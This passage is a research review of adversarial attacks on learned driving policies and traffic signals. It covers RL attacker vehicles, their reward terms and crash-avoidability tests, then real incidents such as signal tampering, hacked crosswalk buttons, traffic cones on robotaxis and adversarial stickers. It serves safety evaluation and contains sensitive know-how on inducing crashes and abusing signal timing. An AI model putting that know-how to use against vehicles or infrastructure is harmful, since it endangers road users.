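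The same training method applies with few changes. Researchers train a driving policy, freeze it, and give a second learner control of one or more nearby vehicles. This learner has to steer and accelerate to reach harmful positions, whereas Schott, Hajri and Lamprier moved the surrounding cars there directly. The second learner's reward defines what counts as harm and which behaviour is acceptable.

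Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, give the attacker a reward with three terms at each time step:

R = r_d + r_c + w × R_nat

The first term rewards the attacker for getting closer to the victim:

r_d = (d₀ − d) / d₀

Here d₀ is the distance between the two cars at the start and d is the distance now. The result is limited to between −1 and 1. If the cars start 40 metres apart, the attacker receives 0.75 at a distance of 10 metres and −0.25 at 50 metres. This gives the attacker some guidance long before it causes its first crash.

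The collision term, r_c, is 1 if the attacker hits the victim, −1 if it hits another vehicle and 0 otherwise. Closeness alone would barely distinguish a crash from a near miss, since d is small in both.

The last term rewards the attacker for driving like a human:

R_nat = (M − KL) / M, limited to values between 0 and 1

Hao and colleagues first trained a model to imitate recorded drivers. In any situation, both this model and the attacker's policy assign probabilities to different accelerations and steering angles. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and M is a typical KL at the start of the attacker's training. The attacker receives 1 if it drives exactly like the model and 0.5 if KL is half of M. The weight w sets how much human-like driving matters compared with causing a crash.

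The balance between the terms can encourage unintended behaviour. The attacker receives the closeness reward at every step but the collision reward only once. In the example, two steps at a distance of 10 metres give a total closeness reward of 1.5, more than the collision reward. If a crash ends the run, the attacker may get more reward by following the victim closely than by hitting it.

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two other rewards for attacking vehicles. The first combines the distance to the victim with a term that keeps several attackers apart and another that keeps them on the road. The second replaces the collision reward with one for heading towards a point where the two vehicles' paths could conflict. In general terms, all of these attackers try to minimise the victim's expected return,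 which usually falls when the victim crashes or leaves the road.

### An early attack at a T-junction

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) applied the method in CARLA, a detailed urban driving simulator. Two victim cars with learned driving policies tried to drive straight across a T-junction while the attacking car turned left. Each car received an 84-by-84-pixel colour camera image and chose one of nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake.

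The victims trained for 610 episodes without an attacker. The attacker then trained for 101 episodes against one of the two frozen victims, and Sharif and Marijan tested it against both over 50 episodes. They compared a collision reward with an off-road reward. Both gave the attacker credit for making progress and driving fast, with a small bonus of 0.05 for being off the road or outside its lane. Only the collision reward added 5 for hitting a vehicle or an object.

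The table shows the results for the first and second victim.

| | No attacker | Attacker with collision reward | Attacker with off-road reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with cars | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
| Collision with other objects | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
| Driving off the road | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Seconds to first collision | – | 59.7 / 28.0 | 13.8 / 14.5 |

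The first three rows show average error rates within an episode, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.55 does not mean that the first victim hit a car in 55 percent of runs.

The attacker that received no reward for collisions caused far more of them. Its off-road bonus seems to apply to its own driving, in which case its reward did not depend on the victims. It learned to leave the road while crossing the junction, and the victims then left the road too or ran into each other. Sharif and Marijan attribute this to the unusual view in the victims' cameras, an effect much like that of the contorted robot in the running game.

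Their experiment does not rule out simpler explanations. The victims had learned to cross the junction without the third car, and the comparison runs had no attacker. A third car that drove normally, moved at random or stayed parked might have disturbed them just as much. Gleave and colleagues used random and motionless opponents to rule out this kind of explanation. Their blinding test could also be used at the junction, by having the simulator leave the attacker out of the victims' camera images. If the victims then drove better, the sight of the attacker would be the cause of their earlier failures.

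The victim policies also drove poorly without an attack; the second had an off-road error rate of 0.28. The network's output controlled the car directly, and the paper describes no separate emergency braking system, so a complete vehicle might have avoided some of these collisions. The results are best read as an early demonstration that a car driven by a learned policy can disturb other cars driven by learned policies, not as a measurement of how vulnerable automated vehicles are.

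### Attacks on highways and in recorded traffic

More recent work focuses more on how the crash happens. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Highway-Env, the same simple simulator that Schott, Hajri and Lamprier used. Their victim first learned to drive among cars that follow hand-written rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. It observed the positions and speeds of five vehicles and could change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

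They then trained an attacker with this reward:

| Outcome | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the victim crashes | 1 |
| Both crash | 0.5 |
| Neither crashes | 0 |
| Only the attacker crashes | −1 |

This reward favours an attacker who tricks the victim into hitting a third car, but the attacker still earns 0.5 for ramming the victim. Suppose an attacker could either ram the victim with certainty or try a manoeuvre that, with probability p, makes the victim crash without involving the attacker, and otherwise has no effect. The manoeuvre earns p on average, so the attacker should ram whenever p is below 0.5. Setting the reward for a joint crash to zero would remove this incentive.

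Srinivasan and colleagues found that the attacker reduced the victim's average reward, but they did not report how often the victim crashed or how many crashes involved the attacker. The victim also earned rewards for driving fast and using the right-hand lane. A lower reward could therefore partly reflect cautious driving, which would be a sensible response to an attacker nearby.

Two studies from 2026 start from recordings of real traffic instead. Both replay scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. They change the paths of one or more recorded vehicles so that an ordinary scene becomes dangerous.

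In *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on knowledge about past crashes chooses a type of collision and one vehicle to cause it. Up to two supporting vehicles may block the victim's way out or press it from behind, but they must not hit the victim. The software then picks a path for each vehicle and discards any combination of paths that leaves the road, violates a traffic signal, demands impossible accelerations or involves more than one colliding vehicle.

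The attack succeeded in 92.6 percent of cases against a victim that replayed its recorded path. In this open-loop test, the victim does not respond to anything, so the result mostly measures whether the software can steer one car into the known path of another.

Closed-loop tests, in which the victim can brake or swerve, are more informative. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks against three controllers that could react. Whenever a controller avoided a collision, the software used its response to retry the attack, rank the candidate paths again and adjust the end of the chosen path. This feedback raised the success rate by 8.0 percentage points against the IDM controller, 7.2 against Cruise and 14.0 against Expert. These figures are gains over the attack without feedback, so they don't show how often the attacks caused collisions. They do show that an attacker benefits from observing the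 victim's reactions and trying again, but on a real road the attacker would rarely get a second attempt from the same starting position.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, attack a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They use 480 scenes, each nine seconds long. For each scene, a network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 possible paths for a vehicle near the victim. The attack picks the path with the highest value of

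P(attacker's path) × P(victim's path, given the attacker's) × P(collision, given both)

The first factor is the probability that an ordinary driver would take this path, given the traffic so far. The second comes from the victim's policy and predicts the victim's response. The third is the probability that the two paths lead to a collision.

Checking many paths against the victim takes a lot of computing time. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a faster way to estimate the victim's return without a full simulation. It represents each vehicle as a rectangle, applies a penalty if the rectangles overlap at any moment, and otherwise rewards the victim's progress along the road. Both this method and that of Mei and colleagues produce hostile traffic to retrain the victim.

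### The same search as a test and as an attack

Most of these researchers want to find failures before the public encounters them. A manufacturer that tests only in ordinary traffic may wait a long time for a dangerous situation, while a learned adversary can produce one in almost every run. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a method that speeds up safety evaluation by several orders of magnitude by having background vehicles learn when to make a hostile manoeuvre. An attacker could use the same algorithm and simulator for a different purpose.

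A tester needs to know which failures are likely on the road. The first factor in Mei and colleagues' formula, the probability that ordinary drivers choose a given path, accounts for this. Suppose ordinary drivers make a slightly tight merge with probability 0.2, and the merge makes the victim crash with probability 0.1. The product is 0.02. Another path, cutting across two lanes and then braking hard, makes the victim crash with probability 0.9, but ordinary drivers choose it with probability 0.001, so the product is only 0.0009. The formula selects the merge, which is the more urgent problem for the manufacturer.

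An attacker would choose the other path even though few drivers would take it, because he can decide to take it himself. For him, the first factor should be 1 for anything his car can physically do and 0 for everything else. So a policy that does well in tests weighted by ordinary driving could still have a weakness that a hostile driver can exploit nearly every time.

Testers also want to find many different failures, while an attacker needs only one that works reliably. Success rates in simulation overstate this reliability, because a simulator can reset every vehicle to the same position, which a driver on a public road cannot do. A path that causes a crash in one recorded scene may fail if the victim starts two metres further back or a lorry occupies the next lane. A trained hostile policy, like the one in the highway experiment, is closer to a usable attack than a fixed path, because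 it chooses a new action at each step and can adjust to the situation.

The attacker also needs a driving policy to train against. Sharif and Marijan's attacker took 57,728 steps to learn its behaviour in a simulator, with no limit on crashes. Training the same way against a commercial vehicle would require a copy of its driving software or a good imitation. Attacks may transfer between similar policies, and the attacker at the T-junction disturbed a victim it had not trained against. However, both victims had learned with the same method at the same junction, so this is little evidence that an attack would transfer to a different manufacturer's vehicle.

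### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

A driver who is willing to wreck his own car can hit almost any other car. If simulated attackers mostly do this, their success reveals little about the victim's policy and gives engineers nothing to repair, just as no signal policy could keep the queues from growing at the permanently obstructed intersection. A simulated attacker loses nothing by wrecking its own car, so it has an incentive to cause such crashes unless the reward or the rules prevent it.

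Hao and colleagues report that earlier attack methods caused head-on, rear-to-rear and T-shaped collisions, which they consider counter-intuitive and misleading as safety tests. In an example from Mei and colleagues, a vehicle drives into the victim's side from the next lane, and the victim cannot avoid the collision. In a related result from the running game, Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner to resist the contorted opponent, but a new adversary learned to lie on the ground and trip the runner instead.

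In one common case, both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the attacker cuts in front of the victim and immediately brakes as hard as possible. The victim can brake equally hard but needs half a second to react. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they are braking, so the victim can avoid a collision only if the gap between them is longer than the distance it covers while reacting, which is 20 × 0.5, or 10 metres.

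If the attacker cuts in 15 metres ahead, the victim can stop with 5 metres to spare, so a crash would show a weakness in its policy. If the attacker leaves only 5 metres, braking cannot prevent a crash. The victim could avoid one only by swerving into a free lane, or by having slowed down earlier when the attacker drew alongside. A success rate that counts both crashes equally does not measure how often the victim drove badly.

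An unavoidable crash does not show a weakness of learned control, because the same manoeuvre would work against a human driver, though it still serves the attacker and injures its victims just as badly. Researchers have tried to exclude such crashes in three ways: making the attacker drive like a human, making it obey traffic rules, and checking whether another driver could have escaped.

### Human-like driving and traffic rules

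Hao and colleagues reward the attacking vehicles for driving like humans, to exclude strange crashes. They built their model of human drivers from two datasets, NGSIM, which covers highway traffic in the United States, and INTERACTION, which covers junctions in several countries. They report that their method generates realistic dangerous situations 44 percent more efficiently than a baseline. The car under attack followed hand-written rules, so the experiment tests the quality of the attacks more than the robustness of learned driving policies.

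The model's training data left out simulated runs that stopped early because of a collision, so the model describes how people drive when nothing goes wrong. An attacker that stays close to it may not reproduce the mistakes that human drivers make before real crashes. The reward also compares actions one at a time. Changing lane and braking are each normal, but a driver who does both in front of the same car at the worst moment may be trying to cause a crash.

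Requiring simulated vehicles to drive like humans is sensible in safety testing, because it keeps the tests close to the traffic that the tested vehicle will meet. The requirement makes less sense for a hostile driver, who is limited by tyre grip and engine power but does not have to drive like the people in a dataset. Results from simulated attacks that strongly favour human-like driving may therefore underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do.

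Human-like driving can still cause an unavoidable crash. Mei and colleagues note that a path can be reasonable for the other vehicle and still leave the victim with no good response. The cut-in at 5 metres is an example, since impatient drivers sometimes merge that closely.

A stricter filter would apply traffic rules and count a crash against the victim only if the attacker had driven lawfully. None of the rewards described above contains such a rule. Wang and colleagues come closest. They reject attacks in which a vehicle leaves the road or violates a signal, and they allow only one vehicle to hit the victim. The success rate was 92.4 percent with the rule and physical constraints applied together, and 92.6 percent without them. No run ended in a collision with several vehicles, so it is at least clear which one was involved.

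Knowing which vehicle hit the victim does not settle who was at fault. A driver can keep to the road, obey every signal and still cut in much too close. Fault is even harder to judge in the open-loop test, where the victim replays its recorded path. If the attacker stops lawfully in front of the victim, the victim drives into the back of the attacker. Most people would blame the car behind, but in this test it crashes only because it cannot brake.

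The supporting vehicles make the crash harder to avoid by taking away the space the victim would need to escape. Three cars can box in a fourth without breaking any of the rules that the software checks. Such an attack would need three cooperating drivers, so it is less likely than an attack by one. If it did happen, a better driving policy might not help much.

### Whether another driver could have escaped

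Mei and colleagues directly test whether a collision can be avoided. They define a scene as solvable if at least one driving policy could get through it safely. Nobody can try every possible policy, so they use a single rule-based expert driver as a substitute. An attacker's path passes the test if the expert, driving in the victim's place, avoids a collision and completes at least 85 percent of its route.

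Before any correction, the expert coped with 96.05 percent of the proposed paths and failed on 606. These figures match 32 paths for each of the 480 scenes, or 15,360 in total. Unavoidable crashes seem rare among the proposed paths, but they may be more common among the paths the attack uses. It picks the path in each scene that is most likely to work, and a path that even the expert cannot survive is a strong candidate.

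The 606 paths could be concentrated in as few as 19 of the 480 scenes (about 4 percent) or spread across all of them. The share of selected attacks that were unavoidable could therefore be much higher than the 4 percent share among all proposed paths.

Mei and colleagues then adjusted the network that proposes the paths, using pairs of paths from the same scene. They trained it to make the path that the expert had survived more probable than the one that the expert had not. In scenes where the expert failed on every path, they preferred the path on which it got further. After this, the expert failed on only 20 paths. These came from at most 20 scenes, so in at least 460 of the 480 scenes the attack had no unsolvable path left to choose. This result is much stronger than the improvement from 96.05 to 99.87 percent suggests, although the count covers all 480 scenes and so probably includes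 those used for the adjustment.

The remaining attacks still looked dangerous. The shortest time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current motion, averaged 0.58 seconds both before and after the adjustment. The proposed paths stayed about as varied. In Mei and colleagues' examples, aggressive cut-ins, risky left turns and cars squeezing past each other replaced side impacts.

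The weakness of this test is that the expert has perfect information about its surroundings and knows where the other vehicles will go next. In the example with a 5-metre gap, the expert could start braking before the attacker began to change lane, and the crash would count as avoidable. A real driver who needed half a second to react would have hit the attacker. Some of the 99.87 percent may therefore be avoidable only with foresight.

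The test can also wrongly count an attack as unavoidable, because the expert is one hand-written controller and a more skilful driver might survive a path on which it fails. A driver who brakes to a safe stop could also fail the test by completing less than 85 percent of the route. Stopping would often be the right response to a hostile car, so a test of avoidability should probably accept it.

A fairer version would give the expert only what the victim can observe, add a realistic reaction time, and count a safe stop as an escape. Researchers could run several different experts, to reduce the dependence on any one, and report how often the victim crashed in situations where at least one expert escaped. A high rate would be good evidence of a weakness in the victim's policy, whether the other car was hostile or merely badly driven.

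## Field tests and incidents on real roads

People have tampered with real traffic signals and interfered with real robotaxis, but no attacker in these cases misled a learned signal controller with false vehicle reports or trained a hostile driver to make a robotaxi crash, as attackers do in the simulations. Most of the signal cases are intrusions into the equipment, but they still give evidence of how much harm altered signals can do, how hardware limits that harm and how long repairs take. The robotaxi cases are closer to the simulations because the people involved changed only the cars' surroundings or the ride requests sent to them.

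### The Michigan field study

A Michigan road agency let university researchers attack its traffic signals. Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) call their study, *Green Lights Forever*, the first publicly available security evaluation of a deployed traffic-signal system. The agency ran just under a hundred signals, which were linked by a wireless network but each made their own timing decisions. The researchers tested their attacks on live lights at one T-junction.

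Researchers entered the network from outside, without opening a roadside cabinet, and changed the lights on command. They found that an intruder could freeze the lights, make them change faster or slower, and alter the minimum and maximum length of each green. The controller had no learned component. This was not an attack through the environment, because the traffic data stayed accurate and the controller accepted commands it should have rejected.

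Ghena and colleagues lacked the hardware to test false sensor readings, which would have more closely resembled the attacks on I-SIG and the Cologne controller. They cite another 2014 study, in which Cerrudo took full control of a wireless vehicle detector of a type that road agencies bury in the pavement. His work indicated that an attacker could manipulate signal timings through such a detector without entering the controller.

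The agency asked to remain anonymous. FHWA's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) alerted transport departments to the findings and noted the local agency's cooperation. The controller's manufacturer told Ghena and colleagues that it had followed the accepted industry standard, which did not include security. The researchers believed that other manufacturers' equipment had similar weaknesses, but their 2014 study of one agency's network cannot establish how many signals are still vulnerable in 2026.

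### How hardware prevents conflicting greens

Even with control of the T-junction's timing, the researchers could not have given green to two conflicting streams of traffic. A separate device, the malfunction management unit, sits between the controller and the lamps. On its circuit board, a wire connects each pair of phases that may be green at the same time. If the controller turns on two greens with no wire between them, the unit overrides it and switches the intersection to a safe state, which at the T-junction was flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road. The unit also intervenes if a yellow or red light is too short.

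An intruder on the network cannot rewire the unit's circuit board. The unit also checks only the lights, regardless of what caused them, so it protects a learned controller as well as a conventional one.

The unit does not check whether the timing is sensible. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*, represent the hardware limit in their traffic model as a constraint on the shares of traffic that an intersection admits from each approach:

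p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1

The attacker can choose any shares of the greens that add up to one. In the earlier two-queue example, an attacker could give approach E one green in every five. On average, E would then receive two vehicles per interval and discharge one, so its queue would grow by one vehicle per interval for as long as the attack lasted. Each green would be lawful, so the unit would not intervene.

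Other permitted settings include red on every approach and greens too short to clear a queue. Ghena and colleagues point out that an intruder can also request a forbidden combination, which makes the unit put the intersection into its safe state until a technician visits the cabinet to reset it. Someone with remote access could therefore disable signals faster than technicians could restore them.

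For these reasons, Laszka and colleagues expect the main direct harm from tampering with signals to be severe congestion rather than collisions. Congestion could still harm people indirectly, for example by delaying an ambulance. An intersection with red on every side also confuses drivers, who may eventually cross on red.

The protection depends on a working unit. An intruder with physical access to the cabinet could remove it, an attack that Ghena and colleagues excluded from their threat model. The unit might also fail without tampering. In July 2026, a Denver resident told Denver7 that she had seen the lights at a busy intersection turn green on all sides. The city's transport department found only a possible voltage problem in the controller's log, dated two days after she saw the lights, and nobody suggested an attack. One witness's account is weak evidence that the protection failed,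 but a city should not assume that the protection always works.

### The Los Angeles signals in 2006

On 21 August 2006, during a labour dispute, two Los Angeles transportation engineers disrupted four of the city's traffic signals by disconnecting their control boxes. *Traffic engineers admit hacking* (Olivarez-Giles, 2008) reports that both admitted this and pleaded guilty to illegally accessing a city computer, although Laszka and colleagues still called the tampering "alleged" in 2018. According to the district attorney's office, nobody reported an accident while the signals were down, but the city needed four days to restore them fully.

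The engineers knew which intersections were important to traffic. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), one was at Los Angeles International Airport and the others were in Studio City, Echo Park and Little Tokyo. Grad (2009) writes in *Engineers who hacked into L.A. traffic signal computer, jamming streets, sentenced* that the city had expected trouble and temporarily blocked all engineers from the signal computer, but the two found a way in. A court sentenced each to two years' probation.

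Accounts of what the engineers did to the lights conflict. In their plea, they admitted disconnecting control boxes, but Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, relays a *Los Angeles Times* account that they programmed very long reds on the busiest approaches. Laszka and colleagues quote a similar description as a real example of the attack they model. The engineers may have done both, but the evidence for the long reds comes from press accounts. The case is therefore firm evidence that insiders can take signals out of service, but weaker evidence that anyone has used harmful timings that the hardware allows.

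The slow repair probably mattered as much as the intrusion. Laszka and colleagues measure an attacker's gain as the extra congestion multiplied by how long it lasts, before and after operators respond:

gain = (T_A − T) × Δ_D + (T_M − T) × Δ_M

T is the normal level of congestion, T_A is the level under attack, and T_M is the level after operators adjust the signals they still control. Δ_D is the time until detection, and Δ_M is the time from detection to full recovery. Suppose operators notice an attack after one hour, halve the extra congestion by adjusting nearby signals, and need another 95 hours to recover fully. The first hour contributes one unit of harm and the next 95 hours contribute 47.5, so about 98 percent of the harm comes after detection. Prosecutors said in 2007 that the engineers had changed computer codes to prevent managers from reprogramming the signals, which would have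 prolonged this second period.

The affected equipment followed conventional programming, and the attackers were employees with expert knowledge. A stranger who broadcasts false vehicle positions lacks their knowledge of the city's bottlenecks and cannot lock managers out. The false data would also end when the stranger stopped transmitting.

### Hacked crosswalk buttons in 2025 and 2026

On a weekend in April 2025, someone replaced the "wait" and "walk" messages on pedestrian push-buttons in three Silicon Valley cities with imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. WIRED's *The Dumbest Hack of the Year Exposed a Very Real Problem* reports roughly 20 affected intersections, and a Palo Alto spokesperson quoted in WDEF's *Crosswalk Buttons Hacked To Sound Like Musk, Zuckerberg* confirmed 12 in that city's downtown. By Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the affected buttons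 either played their normal messages again or were silent.

Redwood City Pulse reports that all three jurisdictions disabled the systems in response. Redwood City and the state transport department, which operated the affected buttons in Menlo Park, later said they had fixed the flaw. Palo Alto declined to explain the cause or the solution.

A similar intrusion followed in Denver in March 2026. The city's transport department confirmed to CBS News that someone had changed the audio on crosswalk buttons at two locations on East Colfax Avenue (*Denver crosswalks hacked to transmit vulgar anti-Trump messaging*). The buttons were new and had recently received power, but were not yet meant to be in use. Colorado Politics' *Hacked crosswalks in Denver sound anti-Trump messages* (2026) also reports two locations, citing the department's spokesperson.

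The confirmed change in these events was to the audio, although press coverage of "hacked crosswalks" could suggest that the intruders controlled the lights. The affected buttons have no learned component. But blind pedestrians lost spoken instructions that help them cross safely, first because the intruders changed the audio and then because the cities switched it off.

A pedestrian button can also be an input to the signal, since pressing it may request a walk phase. Someone with no technical skill could press it repeatedly and delay traffic when no one is waiting to cross. None of the confirmed accounts describes false requests of this kind. The intrusions therefore provide little evidence of how a signal would respond to false traffic data, although they show that outsiders have altered equipment at public intersections.

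### Learned signals in regular service

There is no firm evidence that any city runs a reinforcement-learning signal controller in regular service. CTS reported in 2026 that Stern, who led the Minnesota simulation, considers it "just a matter of time" before such controllers reach real signals. His remark implies that they were not yet in regular use, and Kwesiga and colleagues also consider the technology not ready for the field.

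Neither source lists all the world's signals. A city might run a trial at a few intersections, and a supplier might describe its product as artificial intelligence without revealing how it learned its policy. A trial would also differ from regular service because engineers might watch the signal closely and keep a conventional controller ready to take over.

The lack of known attacks on learned signals is therefore weak evidence that they are secure. There may be hardly any to attack, and an attacker today would find far more conventional signals with known weaknesses. The damage in Cologne and Minnesota has only been predicted in simulation, and no field test has yet sent false reports to a learned controller operating with its hardware limits and human operators in place.

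### Physical attacks on vehicle perception

Researchers have attacked vehicles' perception with real objects, but mostly by targeting networks that recognise signs and obstacles, which usually learn from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement. In their paper on safety tests for automated driving, Li and colleagues cite an attack by Evtimov and colleagues that used black and white stickers on stop signs, and one by Tu and colleagues that used an object placed on top of a vehicle to hide the vehicle from detection by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

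A pattern that fools a network in a computer may fail once someone prints it. The camera sees it from changing distances and angles, in different light, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. A common solution is to choose the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views:

maximise over δ the average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Here x is the object's original appearance, δ is the added pattern, and t is a random change of distance, angle or lighting. f is the recognition network, y is the correct label, and L measures the network's error. Designers may also penalise colours that printers cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring points. Li and colleagues describe attacks that project light onto the object from a distance, so an attacker doesn't always have to touch it.

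Li and colleagues report that Sato and colleagues deceived the perception module of a Tesla Model 3 with pictures of traffic signs and other objects made by an image-generating model. This is stronger evidence than an attack on a research network because a manufacturer built the module for use on public roads.

A car can still drive safely after a false detection, because its planner might ignore a sign that appears for only a fraction of a second, or check it against a map. Li and colleagues call this difference between a component's error and the behaviour of the whole vehicle a "semantic gap", and their paper therefore measures collisions and route completion as well as recognition errors. To establish that a sticker endangers people, researchers would have to report whether the whole vehicle braked, steered or failed to stop because of it.

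### Traffic cones and coordinated ride requests

In July 2023, a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to stop driverless cars by a much simpler method, placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of an empty robotaxi. *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023) describes the protest as directed at Waymo and Cruise, which were seeking to expand their services. Fortune (2024) also reports that the cones made the vehicles stop.

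Waymo told Stumpf that the protesters misunderstood how its vehicles operate, called the interference vandalism, and promised to report it to the police. Neither article identifies which part of the system stopped the cars. A learned perception network might have detected an obstacle, a hand-written safety rule might have responded to an unexpected object, or a remote employee might have intervened. The cones are good evidence that outsiders can stop a robotaxi, but they do not demonstrate a weakness in a learned driving policy.

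Stopping is a reasonable response to an object on the bonnet, and a vehicle that stops without hitting anyone would normally pass a safety test. But on a busy street, an attacker may want the vehicle to stop, because this blocks other traffic and takes the vehicle out of service. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by making its cars less likely to stop, but that might increase the risk of a collision.

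Riley Walz, a software engineer, organised a different kind of interference in July 2025. By his account, 50 people went to a long dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk and ordered Waymos at the same time. Bedigan (2025) reports that the service shut down in the immediate area. Fortune (2026) describes a pile-up of vehicles and reports that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Waymo and the state's motor vehicle regulator did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, so the details come largely from Walz.

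Walz called the stunt a denial-of-service attack, after attacks that overwhelm a website with requests. It resembles a false-report attack because it created unusual demand through a channel open to customers. But the requests came from real people at a real location, so a check for fake identities would not have rejected them. The stunt affected the system that assigns cars to passengers, and public accounts do not show whether that system was learned. The cars may have driven correctly throughout, since each was going where a customer had ordered it.

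In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo robotaxi. Fortune wrote at the time that it was hard to tell whether the cause was malice towards robotaxis or celebrations that got out of hand. The incident is not evidence about the car's decisions, because any parked car would have been equally vulnerable.

### Robotaxi failures without an attacker

Some of the most informative recent failures happened without an attack. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026) reports that stalled Waymos blocked streets and that the company paused its service. Human drivers faced the same dark signals, and one told the AP that people darted around the stopped cars.

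The power cut suggests that an attack on signals could also disrupt automated vehicles. If someone disabled the lights at a few busy intersections, as the Los Angeles engineers did, robotaxis might stop there and block traffic further. However, a citywide power cut is a much larger disturbance than four disconnected signals and might overwhelm a company's support staff when a local failure would not, so the incident makes the combined attack plausible but does not show that it would work.

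On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo robotaxi tried to pass them. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the agency confirmed several officers used their cars to block the Waymo, and that it eventually stayed back with the other traffic. The officers were lawfully controlling traffic, but this is a real example of drivers controlling a robotaxi's movement by occupying the road ahead, much like the obstruction in the two-queue example. The Waymo did not crash, so the event is not evidence that a hostile driver could make one crash.

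A day earlier, three driverless Waymos had entered a freeway construction zone. The following week, California's motor vehicle regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones and saying that similar incidents had occurred in May (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended its commercial freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas where it had offered them.

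The construction-zone incidents are only indirectly relevant to attacks. A vehicle that misinterprets a real road closure might also misinterpret a fake one, but the Waymos drove into an area they should have avoided, whereas an attacker would normally use a fake closure to stop or divert them. Kelety's report does not identify the cause of the error, and the ban reflects a danger to workers that exists even without an attacker.

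### What incident reports cannot show

The known incidents are probably easier to notice than the average attack. Anyone who pressed a hacked crosswalk button could hear that something was wrong. Walz publicised his ride requests, and Safe Street Rebel encouraged others to copy its protest. An attacker who wanted a slightly faster journey would have no reason to attract attention, and other drivers might see only a longer queue.

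Ghena and colleagues expected that if an attacker slightly altered the timing between neighbouring signals, the result would look like poor traffic management. Similarly, drivers would probably not report an attack like the simulated one in Cologne, since ten phantom vehicles per lane added only about ten seconds to the average wait.

Even an obvious attack may leave little evidence. WIRED reports that the police investigation into the Silicon Valley buttons went cold because surveillance footage did not help and the buttons do not record who uploads audio. A less noticeable change might never have led to an investigation. Signals that keep logs may record only which lights came on and which detectors were active. Such a log would not distinguish a false vehicle report from a real one if the controller accepted both in the same way.

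Authorities and companies also have reasons to withhold details. The Michigan agency stayed anonymous to protect its equipment, and Ghena and colleagues note that Austin, Texas, kept the results of a 2011 signal-security audit confidential. Redwood City would not describe its later security measures to WIRED for fear of encouraging more attacks. Secrecy may prevent copycat attacks, but it also keeps outsiders from learning whether other intersections have the same weakness.

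Nobody can calculate an attack rate from these cases, because press reports do not include the total number of attempts, including those that failed or went unnoticed, or the number of intersections or vehicle journeys exposed to them. The reports are also more likely to come from places such as San Francisco, where robotaxis are common and residents often post videos of them. A rise in reported interference could therefore mean more attacks, more robotaxis or more people filming.

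## How attacks on signals and attacks on driving compare

This comparison of the two fields is based mainly on simulations, because known incidents cannot support one. In most signal studies the attacker invents vehicles, while in most driving studies the attacker steers a vehicle that exists in the simulation. The other differences in the table largely follow from this one.

| | Traffic signals | Driving policies |
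|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Reports of traffic | The motion of a real vehicle |
| What limits the attack | How many false vehicles the system accepts, and the signal's timing rules | Tyre grip, engine power, road space and the attacker's own risk |
| How fast harm appears | Minutes | Seconds |
| How researchers measure harm | Delay, waiting time or stopped vehicles | Collisions, near misses or lost reward |
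| Who bears it | Drivers on the approaches that lose green time | Mainly people in the vehicles involved |
| Could a perfectly informed controller avoid it? | Usually | Sometimes |

A false vehicle takes up no road space and is almost effortless to copy. Saleh and colleagues' attacker in Cologne could add up to 40 false vehicles on one approach. A hostile driver has one car, and even the coordinated attacks in *KG-ASG* used no more than three cars.

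Most of the limits on a signal attack are design choices, such as a cap on believable vehicle counts, a credential check or a minimum green time. A road authority can tighten them, and a result from one intersection may not hold at another with different settings. Tyre grip and braking distance limit a hostile driver everywhere, as do the risks of injury and arrest, though simulations usually leave out those two risks.

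Harm at a signal builds up over many decisions. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations of I-SIG, no approach was blocked until about 19 minutes in, which would give an operator time to notice and switch to a fixed plan. The driving scenes that Mei and colleagues attacked last nine seconds. Nobody outside the vehicle could intervene that quickly, so the protection has to be on board.

Drivers wait at signals even without an attack, so the percentage increase in delay depends on the normal wait. Ten extra seconds nearly tripled the average wait in Cologne but would increase a 40-second wait by only a quarter. Neither increase can be compared directly with a collision rate. If 1,000 vehicles an hour each lose ten seconds, the total is 2.8 vehicle-hours of delay per hour, but comparing that with crashes still requires a judgment about how many hours of delay are as bad as one crash.

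The two kinds of attack also harm different people. An attack on a traffic signal delays people on other approaches and may slightly benefit traffic on the attacker's own approach, whereas a hostile driver endangers himself, the people in the other car and any bystanders.

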